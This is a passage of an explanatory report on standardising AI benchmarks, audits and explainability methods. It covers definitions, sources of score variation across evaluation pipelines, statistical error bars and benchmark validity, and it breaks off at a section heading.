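# Standardising AI benchmarks, audits and tests of explainability and interpretability

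## What a benchmark, an audit, an explanation and a standard are

Standardising AI assessment means setting common rules for how people test, inspect and explain AI systems. Benchmarks turn a system's answers into a score. In an audit, an assessor checks a system or its developer against stated criteria. Explainability and interpretability are two families of methods for finding out why a system produced a particular output. Laboratories, companies and public bodies already do this work, but mostly each in its own way, so two assessments of the same system may give different results for reasons unrelated to the system.

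A hypothetical example helps distinguish these activities. Suppose a company sells a hiring model built as a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Given a job advertisement and a résumé, the model answers yes or no to whether the applicant should be interviewed. A hospital is considering using it to sort applications from nurses.

### Scoring the model

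The hospital first looks at the model's benchmark score. *BetterBench*, a framework by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues for judging the quality of benchmarks, uses a definition in which a benchmark is one or more datasets and a metric that together represent some task or ability. A community of researchers must also have adopted the combination as a shared way to compare methods. Under this definition, a set of test questions that only one company uses is a private test, not a benchmark.

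For the hiring model, the dataset might hold 1,000 résumés, each with a verdict on which experienced recruiters agreed. The metric is the rule for turning the model's answers into a score. Suppose the recruiters marked 200 of the résumés as worth an interview, and the model picks 150, of which 120 are among those 200. Its accuracy is 89%, since it correctly picks 120 résumés and correctly rejects 770. Its precision (the share of its picks that were good) is 80%, and its recall (the share of good candidates that it found) is 60%. A model that rejected everybody would still reach 80% accuracy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also uses hiring to show why the choice of metric matters. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates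 should look at recall, and one who mainly wants to filter out unqualified people should look at precision.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a benchmark is always a sample, because nobody can test a model on every résumé it might be given. The paper contrasts benchmarks with the Turing test, whose outcome depends on a human judge's impression. A fixed metric removes that discretion, but it does not settle whether a model that agrees with recruiters is picking good nurses. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

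Besides a dataset and a metric, a test also needs an instruction to the model, model settings, a number of attempts and a rule for handling unclear replies such as "perhaps". The evaluation protocol is the full procedure, including these choices, the items and the scoring. The evaluation harness is the software that carries it out. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that benchmarks define the "what" of evaluation and harnesses provide the "how". A harness calls the model, loads the data, computes the metric and reports the result; LM Eval and HELM are two well-known examples. Under the paper's definition, a folder of test questions is not a harness, and neither is a code library that only calculates scores.

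People use even these basic terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation framework" for what Zhao and colleagues call a harness. It also uses "evaluation" for a single set of test tasks. It notes in a footnote that others often call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity.

### Auditing it

A score from the vendor may not satisfy the hospital, which can ask for an audit by an outside firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit is meant to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The firm might rerun the benchmark, but it would also examine other evidence.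 It could read the records of how the vendor trained the model, interview staff, and check a specific promise, such as that the vendor removes applicants' names before the model reads their résumés. The firm then reports its conclusion against the criteria, so the hospital learns whether the vendor's claims are accurate, which it could not learn from a benchmark score.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, names three conditions for calling something an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the whole system and its risks. The second condition is hard to meet in a young field, which may not yet have a standard to audit against.

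Many researchers use "audit" more loosely. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a "paired correspondence audit" of language models as résumé screeners. In this type of study, researchers submit matched applications that differ in the candidate's apparent race or gender, then compare the answers. They need no client, certification scheme or access to the vendor's files. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive and retrospective. A vendor who advertises that its hiring model "passed an audit" could mean any of these.

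Definitions of related terms also differ. For Brundage and colleagues, verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, evaluation means any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, and an assessment may involve either or both. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines verification more narrowly, as checking that a product meets the specification its makers worked from. Validation is checking that the product suits its intended use. Validating the hiring model therefore requires knowing what the hospital needs, while the vendor can verify it without knowing anything about the hospital. The same outline treats testing as one of many evaluation methods and requires it to follow a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. These definitions are not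 final. In August 2026, NIST again invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Explaining one rejection

The hospital buys the model, and the model turns down an applicant, who wants to know why. Her request falls under explainability, which means giving reasons for a model's outputs in a form that people can use. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a joint specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines explainability as a property of a system that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. The audience matters because an explanation that helps the vendor's engineers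 fix a bug may be useless to the applicant.

ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of that specification distinguishes two things an explanation can express: a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, and a justification, which gives enough information to choose that decision without assuming anything about what affected it. Suppose the hospital truthfully tells the applicant that she has none of the intensive care experience the advertisement required. That would be reason enough to reject her, but the model may have output "no" because of a two-year gap in her employment, and perhaps would have done so whatever her experience. In that case, the hospital has given her a justification but no rationale, which still counts as an explanation under the draft's wording. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects what the model actually computed.

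### Looking inside

A researcher with access to the model's internals can use them to investigate the same rejection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a given way. A purely behavioural study would only observe the model's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, studies the internal computation itself. As a neural network processes a résumé, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in those numbers that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as "this candidate is an expert".

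Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined a hiring task in this way, and their procedure shows what such work involves. They wrote one set of sentences in which the speaker is experienced ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which the speaker is a beginner. They ran both sets through a model, averaged the activations for each and subtracted the beginner average from the expert average. The difference is a direction, **e**, in the space of activations. If **h** stands for the activations at the end of a new prompt, then

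E = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖

measures how far that prompt lies along the expert direction. A high value of E alone proves little, since the pattern might accompany the model's decision without contributing to it. So they also intervened. They replaced **h** with **h** + α**e**, where α sets the strength and sign of the push, and watched whether the model's yes or no changed. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a related intervention, also on models that screen résumés, in which the researchers located directions that correlate with race and gender and removed them while the model was running. For the rejected nurse, the equivalent would be to look for a direction that represents career breaks, take it out, and see whether the no becomes a yes.

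Official usage is least settled for "explainability" and "interpretability". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that NIST is now revising, uses explainability for "how" a system made a decision and interpretability for "why" it did and what the decision means to the user. An earlier NIST report (2021) likewise ties interpretation to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values. Barez and colleagues mean almost the reverse, since their notion of interpretability involves opening up the network. ISO/IEC uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for both and acknowledges that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency". If the hospital's contract demands an "interpretable" model, the two parties could sign it with different products in mind.

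### Kinds of standard

"Standard" has a formal meaning and several informal ones. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, formally defines a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Standardization and related activities* (2004), which ISO and IEC confirmed as current in February 2026. Most of what AI researchers call standards would not meet this definition, so it is more useful to arrange the various kinds by how binding they are.

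The loosest kind of standard is a practice that spreads as researchers adopt it. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a suite of language tasks, gave research groups common protocols in this way, as Zhao and colleagues recount. No committee has to vote on such a standard, and a researcher who ignores it risks only that readers cannot tell how the result compares with others.

A shared file format is a little stricter, because a computer can check whether a file conforms, though using the format is still voluntary. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language for specifying benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as a program, a scoring function and a dataset, B = (P, S, D), and a run as a benchmark paired with the AI system that takes it, R = (B, AI). Each concept has exactly one valid spelling, and the software doesn't repair faulty definitions or fill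 gaps with hidden defaults.

Next comes published guidance, in which a body with some authority recommends a way of working. The International Network's guide is one example. Another is AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests that NIST released for public comment in January 2026. NIST says in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

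A formal standard needs a vote, and an international standard from ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. Consensus under the ISO/IEC procedures also requires the resolution of substantial objections (ISO/IEC, 1994). NIST is trying to speed up the process with "zero drafts", texts that it prepares with public input and then hands over to standards bodies. Its draft on AI testing is to go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee accepts the project, NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. Companies and industry groups also write standards without these procedures. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) accepts that such documents may suit their purpose perfectly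 well, but denies that they share the attributes of a formal international standard.

A formal standard is voluntary in itself. It gains force when a law relies on it, usually because legislators have set a general requirement and left the technical detail to a standards body. In the European Union, harmonised standards fill this role, and anyone who follows them is presumed to comply with the law in question.

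The order reflects how binding each one is, not its quality or how widely it is used. A benchmark that everyone uses out of habit can shape a field more than a document that was approved by vote but that few people have read.

### Four things to standardise

People who call for "standardisation" often mean different things by it. They may want to standardise the test, the procedure, the report or the tester, and each choice leaves something else free to vary.

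| What the standard fixes | In the hiring case | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The same 1,000 résumés, verdicts and scoring rule | Prompt wording, model settings, number of attempts |
| The procedure | One agreed way to prompt, run and score | The choice of résumés |
| The report | The same fields in every write-up, such as model version and prompt | The testing itself, though readers can see how it differed |
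| The tester | Evidence that the auditing firm is competent and impartial | The methods that the firm selects |

A standard that fixes more of a test is not always better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep scoring identical across models in every case, but not always prompts. A prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do, so an evaluator who wants to know a model's full ability has to adjust prompts and settings to bring it out, which specialists call elicitation. The NIST framework of August 2026 sets out four stages by which an organisation designs an assessment for its own purposes, but it does not prescribe the test itself, so a hospital and a bank could both follow it and end up with entirely different tests.

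Standardising reports places fewer demands on the people who run the tests. In July 2026 NIST published draft templates for documenting datasets and models, the first document in the zero-draft project according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want a common structure for audit reports too, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also propose to standardise the testers through accreditation, in which an authority formally recognises that an assessor is competent and impartial. An "auditor of auditors" would have the power to withdraw accreditation.

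Demand for standards comes from several groups. Researchers want comparable results, but incompatible evaluation frameworks make comparison difficult, which Zhao and colleagues list among the well-documented problems. Buyers want evidence that they can use without a laboratory of their own. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that adopters use evaluations to learn whether a system can take over particular tasks, while developers and regulators use them to decide whether it is safe to deploy. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers need standardised, quantifiable data on risk before they can write cover. Regulators need criteria that they can enforce. An inspector cannot check whether a hiring model is "fair", for example, until someone has chosen a test and a threshold. In the United States, policymakers, industry leaders and advocates have all called for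 independent assessment, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), although there is little agreement on which risks matter most. The amount of detail needed also varies, since a researcher who wanted to repeat a test would need every prompt, while a hospital manager might be content with a two-page summary from an accredited firm.

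## Why the same test gives different scores

In 2023, followers of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower there on the MMLU benchmark than in Meta's own paper. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, with four options each. Hugging Face, the company behind the ranking, ran the model through three programs that administer MMLU and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The model scored 63.7% with HELM, 63.6% with code from the benchmark's creators, and 48.8% with LM Eval, the program the ranking used.

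The questions were the same each time, and the prompts differed only slightly. LM Eval, for instance, left out an opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" above the options. The programs differed more in what they treated as an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The creators' code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability, even if some other token was more probable. HELM took the most probable of all tokens and gave credit only if it was the right letter. LM Eval compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

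The choice of program also changed the ranking. With HELM, LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 63.7% to 57.1%, but with LM Eval, Falcon won by 52.7% to 48.8%. No fixed correction could have converted one set of scores into the other, because some weaker models did better under LM Eval, such as GPT-NeoX 20B, which rose from 25.6% to 33.3%. Contributors to LM Eval soon resolved this discrepancy by rewriting its MMLU code to match the original. But a year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cited outside researchers who had measured 65.22% where Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8%, and criticised developers for publishing too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

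Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model *m* as a chain of operations:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of items, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model, E extracts and scores its answers, and A combines the results into one number. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so an early fault carries through to the final number. An audit of ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks found 15 recurring faults, spread over all five stages.

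### Which items

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. SecBench's creators report that their cybersecurity benchmark has 47,910 questions, but they have released only 3,000, and Berriche and colleagues could use only the 661 of those that are in English.

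Items can also change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Every Eval Ever*, which proposes a common format for results, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with HELM's official ones item by item. They matched items using a code computed from the text of each prompt and its correct answer, so two items matched only if their text was identical. This worked in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The three failures all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from pairs of product listings. The official run and the rerun used the same random seed, and each had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but they had no items in common, so matching by ID number would have compared answers to different questions. The items differed because a newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, had ordered a table's rows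 differently before HELM drew its sample.

### The prompt

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. Even so, Epoch AI found that four popular code libraries each used a different prompt for it, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread. Epoch AI thinks prompt wording now matters little for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at least on tests this simple to run.

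Other combinations of model and prompt are much more fragile. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, putting the same five worked examples before each question and changing only their order. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. He tried five orders on one model, so the result shows that order can have a very large effect, but not that it usually does. In the cybersecurity audit, the prompt for the CyberMetric benchmark contained a placeholder where the answer should go. Two of the ten models mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder, and another continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

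### Settings and hosting

Every run limits how many tokens the model may write, and a low limit can lower the score by cutting off answers. Verma varied this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the share of answers cut off from 59.2% to 0.2% and increased the score from 51.55% to 93.18%.

A token limit can also be too low for the service that hosts the model. The SecEval benchmark allows five tokens per answer, but Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because the scoring code counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

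A "stop sequence", a piece of text at which the software ends the answer, causes similar damage. It is often a line break, as in RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the audit. The model Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its preliminary reasoning, so the software cut it off before it had answered. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. The HELM reruns uncovered an older example of the same fault. In the official results for a test of synthetic reasoning, the Pythia model's answers were all blank and scored zero. Batzner and colleagues traced this to a line break at the start of each answer, which made HELM cut off all the text. HELM had sent the official requests to a hosting company, while the rerun used a local copy of the model, whose answers were not blank.

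The software that runs a model can change its score, even with identical settings. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five of these programs, known as inference engines, and a reference implementation by running five open models on four benchmarks. The comparison kept the model weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same, and the models always picked their most probable token. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where a small DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with the reference implementation and 61.87% with the Ollama engine.

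Much of that gap came from defaults that a user would hardly notice. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalised the model for repeating itself, which is harmful in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Other differences are harder to remove. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so engines that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. This occasionally changes which token the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. Disabling one speed optimisation changed the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

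The models' ranking matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, though Pape and colleagues point out that most of their models had scores that were far apart to begin with. Readers often cannot check a paper for such effects. Of 2,257 recent conference papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

Evaluators who rent access to a model have even less control. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others refused requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers. It normally resolves errors before it reports a score, so this experiment exaggerates the differences.

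### The scaffold

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the instructions and the loop that feeds results back to the model. Batzner and colleagues collected results for the same model with different scaffolds on CocoaBench, which tests general digital tasks, and CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research.

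| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $111.40 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166.30 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342.40 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87.20 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $331.80 |
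| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412.40 |

On CocoaBench, OpenClaw cost about 50% more than Codex for the same accuracy. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold reverses the ranking of two models. Opus 4.5 beats the older Opus 4.1 by more than 35 points with Claude Code, but loses to it by nine with CORE-Agent. Both benchmarks therefore measure a model and its scaffold together.

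These figures come from existing records, so they isolate the scaffold's effect less strictly than a controlled experiment would. Epoch AI reports smaller but still large effects on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Whether to fix one scaffold for all models or use the best one for each depends on the purpose of the test.

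### Reading and scoring the answers

After a model writes its response, a program has to extract the final answer. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

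For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can skip extraction and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, as two of the MMLU programs did in 2023. The choice of method can still change which current model scores higher. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% on written answers and 59.2% on probabilities.

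Sometimes two evaluators use the same name for different formulas. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The negative logarithms of these probabilities add up to the total loss, L. To make texts of different lengths comparable, the evaluator divides L by the length of the text and takes the exponential. Length can mean the number of tokens or the number of words:

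PPL(token) = exp(L / N_tokens)

PPL(word) = exp(L / N_words)

Batzner and colleagues report two perplexities for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both use the same summed loss, but dividing it by the number of tokens gives 5.47, while dividing it by the number of words gives 8.79. These values imply that the text has ln 8.79 / ln 5.47 ≈ 1.28 tokens per word. For example, a 1,000-word passage with a total loss of 2,174 would have about 1,280 tokens. Its loss per token would be 2,174 / 1,280 ≈ 1.70, and exp(1.70) ≈ 5.47. Its loss per word would be 2.174, and exp(2.174) ≈ 8.79.

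Both figures come from the same predictions. But common compression scripts report the token version and LM Eval reports the word version, so a researcher who compared a compressed model's 8.79 with a published 5.47 would wrongly conclude that compression had badly damaged the model. The gap also varies by model, because models split text into tokens differently. For OPT-6.7B, the token version is 10.86 and the word version is 12.29.

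### Averaging

The last step combines many item scores into one, and the evaluator must decide how to score answers that the program could not read. On one task, the benchmark's code could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The official method leaves out unreadable answers, which gives a score of 100.0%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with their own harness, the model scored 70.9%, so both earlier figures were badly off.

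They then applied that harness, with consistent prompts, settings and scoring, to all eight benchmarks. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On the cybersecurity part of MMLU, the new ranking partly reversed the old one, with a rank correlation of −0.47. Their harness is not neutral either, because it uses a language model to interpret the answers. They present it as a diagnostic tool, not as the correct way to score.

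Many of the largest gaps in this research come from simple faults, such as blank answers or error messages that the software scored as if they were answers. An evaluator who read a few dozen outputs would catch most of them. Reasonable ways of running the same test can give much closer scores. In one of Verma's experiments, three workable ways of running MMLU gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, while a mismatched fourth gave 21.1%. A two-point difference is harder to spot, but it is often enough to change which model comes first.

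### How much is chance

Small differences also arise by chance, even when two evaluators follow exactly the same protocol. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and the score it would get on the whole pool, is

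SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Suppose model A scores 84% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and model B scores 80%.

- For A, SE = √(0.84 × 0.16 / 198) ≈ 2.6 points, and the interval runs from 78.9% to 89.1%.
- For B, SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 198) ≈ 2.8 points, and the interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6%.

The intervals overlap heavily, but overlap alone is not a proper test, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.6² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.9 points. The difference would then be 4 points, give or take 7.6, so B could easily be the better model.

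That calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for almost every model and others are easy for almost every model, and this shared variation says nothing about which model is better. Comparing the models question by question removes it. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference becomes

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

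When two models take the same test, the difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose model A got 166 questions right and model B got 158, or roughly 84% and 80%. If A alone was right on 10 questions and B alone on 2, the difference is 4.0 points, give or take 3.4, and A is probably better. If A alone was right on 30 and B alone on 22, both scores stay the same, but the margin of error grows to 7.1 points, too wide to show which model is better. Readers can't tell these cases apart from overall scores, so evaluators need to publish results for each question.

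Real models usually fall in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. For A and B this is about 2.7 points, so a gap of 4 would still fall short of the 5.3 needed. Pairing helps, but with 198 questions and one answer to each, it will often not be enough to tell two models apart.

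Asking each question several times also makes scores more precise, because a model that picks its tokens partly at random may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In the HELM reruns, the official and new scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two independent attempts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When *p* is 4%, this is about 92%, so random token choice could explain this much disagreement without any fault in the software.

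Repeated answers average out this kind of noise, but not the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. With K answers per question, the standard error is

SE = √((V_questions + V_answers / K) / n)

where V_questions is the variation in difficulty between questions and V_answers is the average variation between attempts at the same question. In an example that Miller works through, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, while no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers that to 8, and pairing with repeated answers to between 2 and 4.

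The formulas also assume that questions are independent, which they often are not. MGSM's 2,500 mathematics questions are 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails one in English will probably fail it in French too. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text.

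### These questions, or questions like them

A score's uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

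If a model always gives the same answers and gets 84% of GPQA-Diamond right, its benchmark accuracy is 84% with no uncertainty, because another run would produce the same result. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by several points, since it might have scored higher or lower on another 198 questions of the same kind. In the formula above, V_questions therefore applies only to generalised accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without any good evidence that they differ on similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of current models may be in this position, and the usual error bars, based on a simple average, are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy.

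To estimate generalised accuracy more precisely, the report uses generalised linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. A basic model of this kind assumes that the probability P of a correct answer depends on the ability *a* of the AI model and the difficulty *d* of the question:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − d

An evaluator can treat the difficulties of a test's questions as random draws from a common distribution. The evaluator uses all the AI models' right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and how widely difficulty varies, then calculates each model's expected accuracy on new questions from the same distribution. Because every model's answers help to estimate the difficulties, this method can extract more information from the same data than averaging each model's answers separately.

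Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, with narrower intervals. These intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data and may be too narrow if the assumptions are wrong, although the method offers some ways to check them.

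The method also shows patterns that an average score doesn't. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to what the models found difficult. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard both had an average score of roughly 83%, but their results varied in different ways. On word problems about simple tables, models tended to give consistent results when a question was repeated and to vary more between questions. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent when a question was repeated. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would do better to add questions to the table task and repeat questions in the logic task.

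None of these intervals allows for the choices described earlier in the section. A different inference engine lowered the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by more than 16 points, although the score's standard error is just over one point. Some researchers now try to include such choices in the error estimate, starting with the AI "judges" that grade open-ended answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that extra test items cannot reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculates that standard errors in his applications were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. More data makes the problem worse, because the reported interval shrinks around a score that may still be wrong. Messing proposes running a small pilot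 with several judges and prompts, measuring how much each contributes to the error, and spending the rest of the budget where it reduces the error most.

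## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

A benchmark's scores can mislead even if every laboratory runs it in exactly the same way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, which were present in most of the positive training images. When the researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by more than 20%. Any hospital that repeated the original test would have got the same high score, but learned little about whether the model could find an untreated collapsed lung.

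### From a definition to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain of decisions. Its creators define what they want to measure, choose a task to represent it, collect items, pick a metric and make a claim about what the scores mean. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, the model has to work out that Peter pays $7 for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each.

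GSM8K's creators present it as a way to probe "informal reasoning". They say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but don't say how much of each a question demands. A model that gets a question wrong may have misread it or reasoned badly, and the score is the same either way. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with the skills it needs.

The task also tests arithmetic, because the model has to multiply 20 by 0.25. A model could plan the solution correctly and still get the multiplication wrong. The creators gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so other evaluators might test without it. One remedy is to ask for an expression, such as 20 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50, and let the scoring software calculate the result.

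Some benchmark questions are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives the example of a $20,000 car that loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year and arrives at $7,400. A model that takes 21% off the remaining value each year gets about $9,861 and is marked wrong. Models also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because they saw some of the originals in training, a problem known as contamination.

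The metric checks whether the model's final number matches the answer key. In the HELM results that Truong and colleagues examined, the software accepted "$7" as the answer to one question but rejected "$7.00". It also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00". About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid in some way, 28 of them because of faulty grading.

Finally, someone has to interpret the score. Saying that a model solved 95% of the problems is a very limited claim. Anyone who says that it can do school mathematics is assuming that the problems represent school mathematics well, and anyone who says that it can reason is assuming much more. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who extends the result to logical reasoning.

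A common protocol could settle the questions about the calculator and the grading. It would not fix an unclear definition or a wrong answer key, so every laboratory that followed it would make the same mistake.

### How common the weaknesses are

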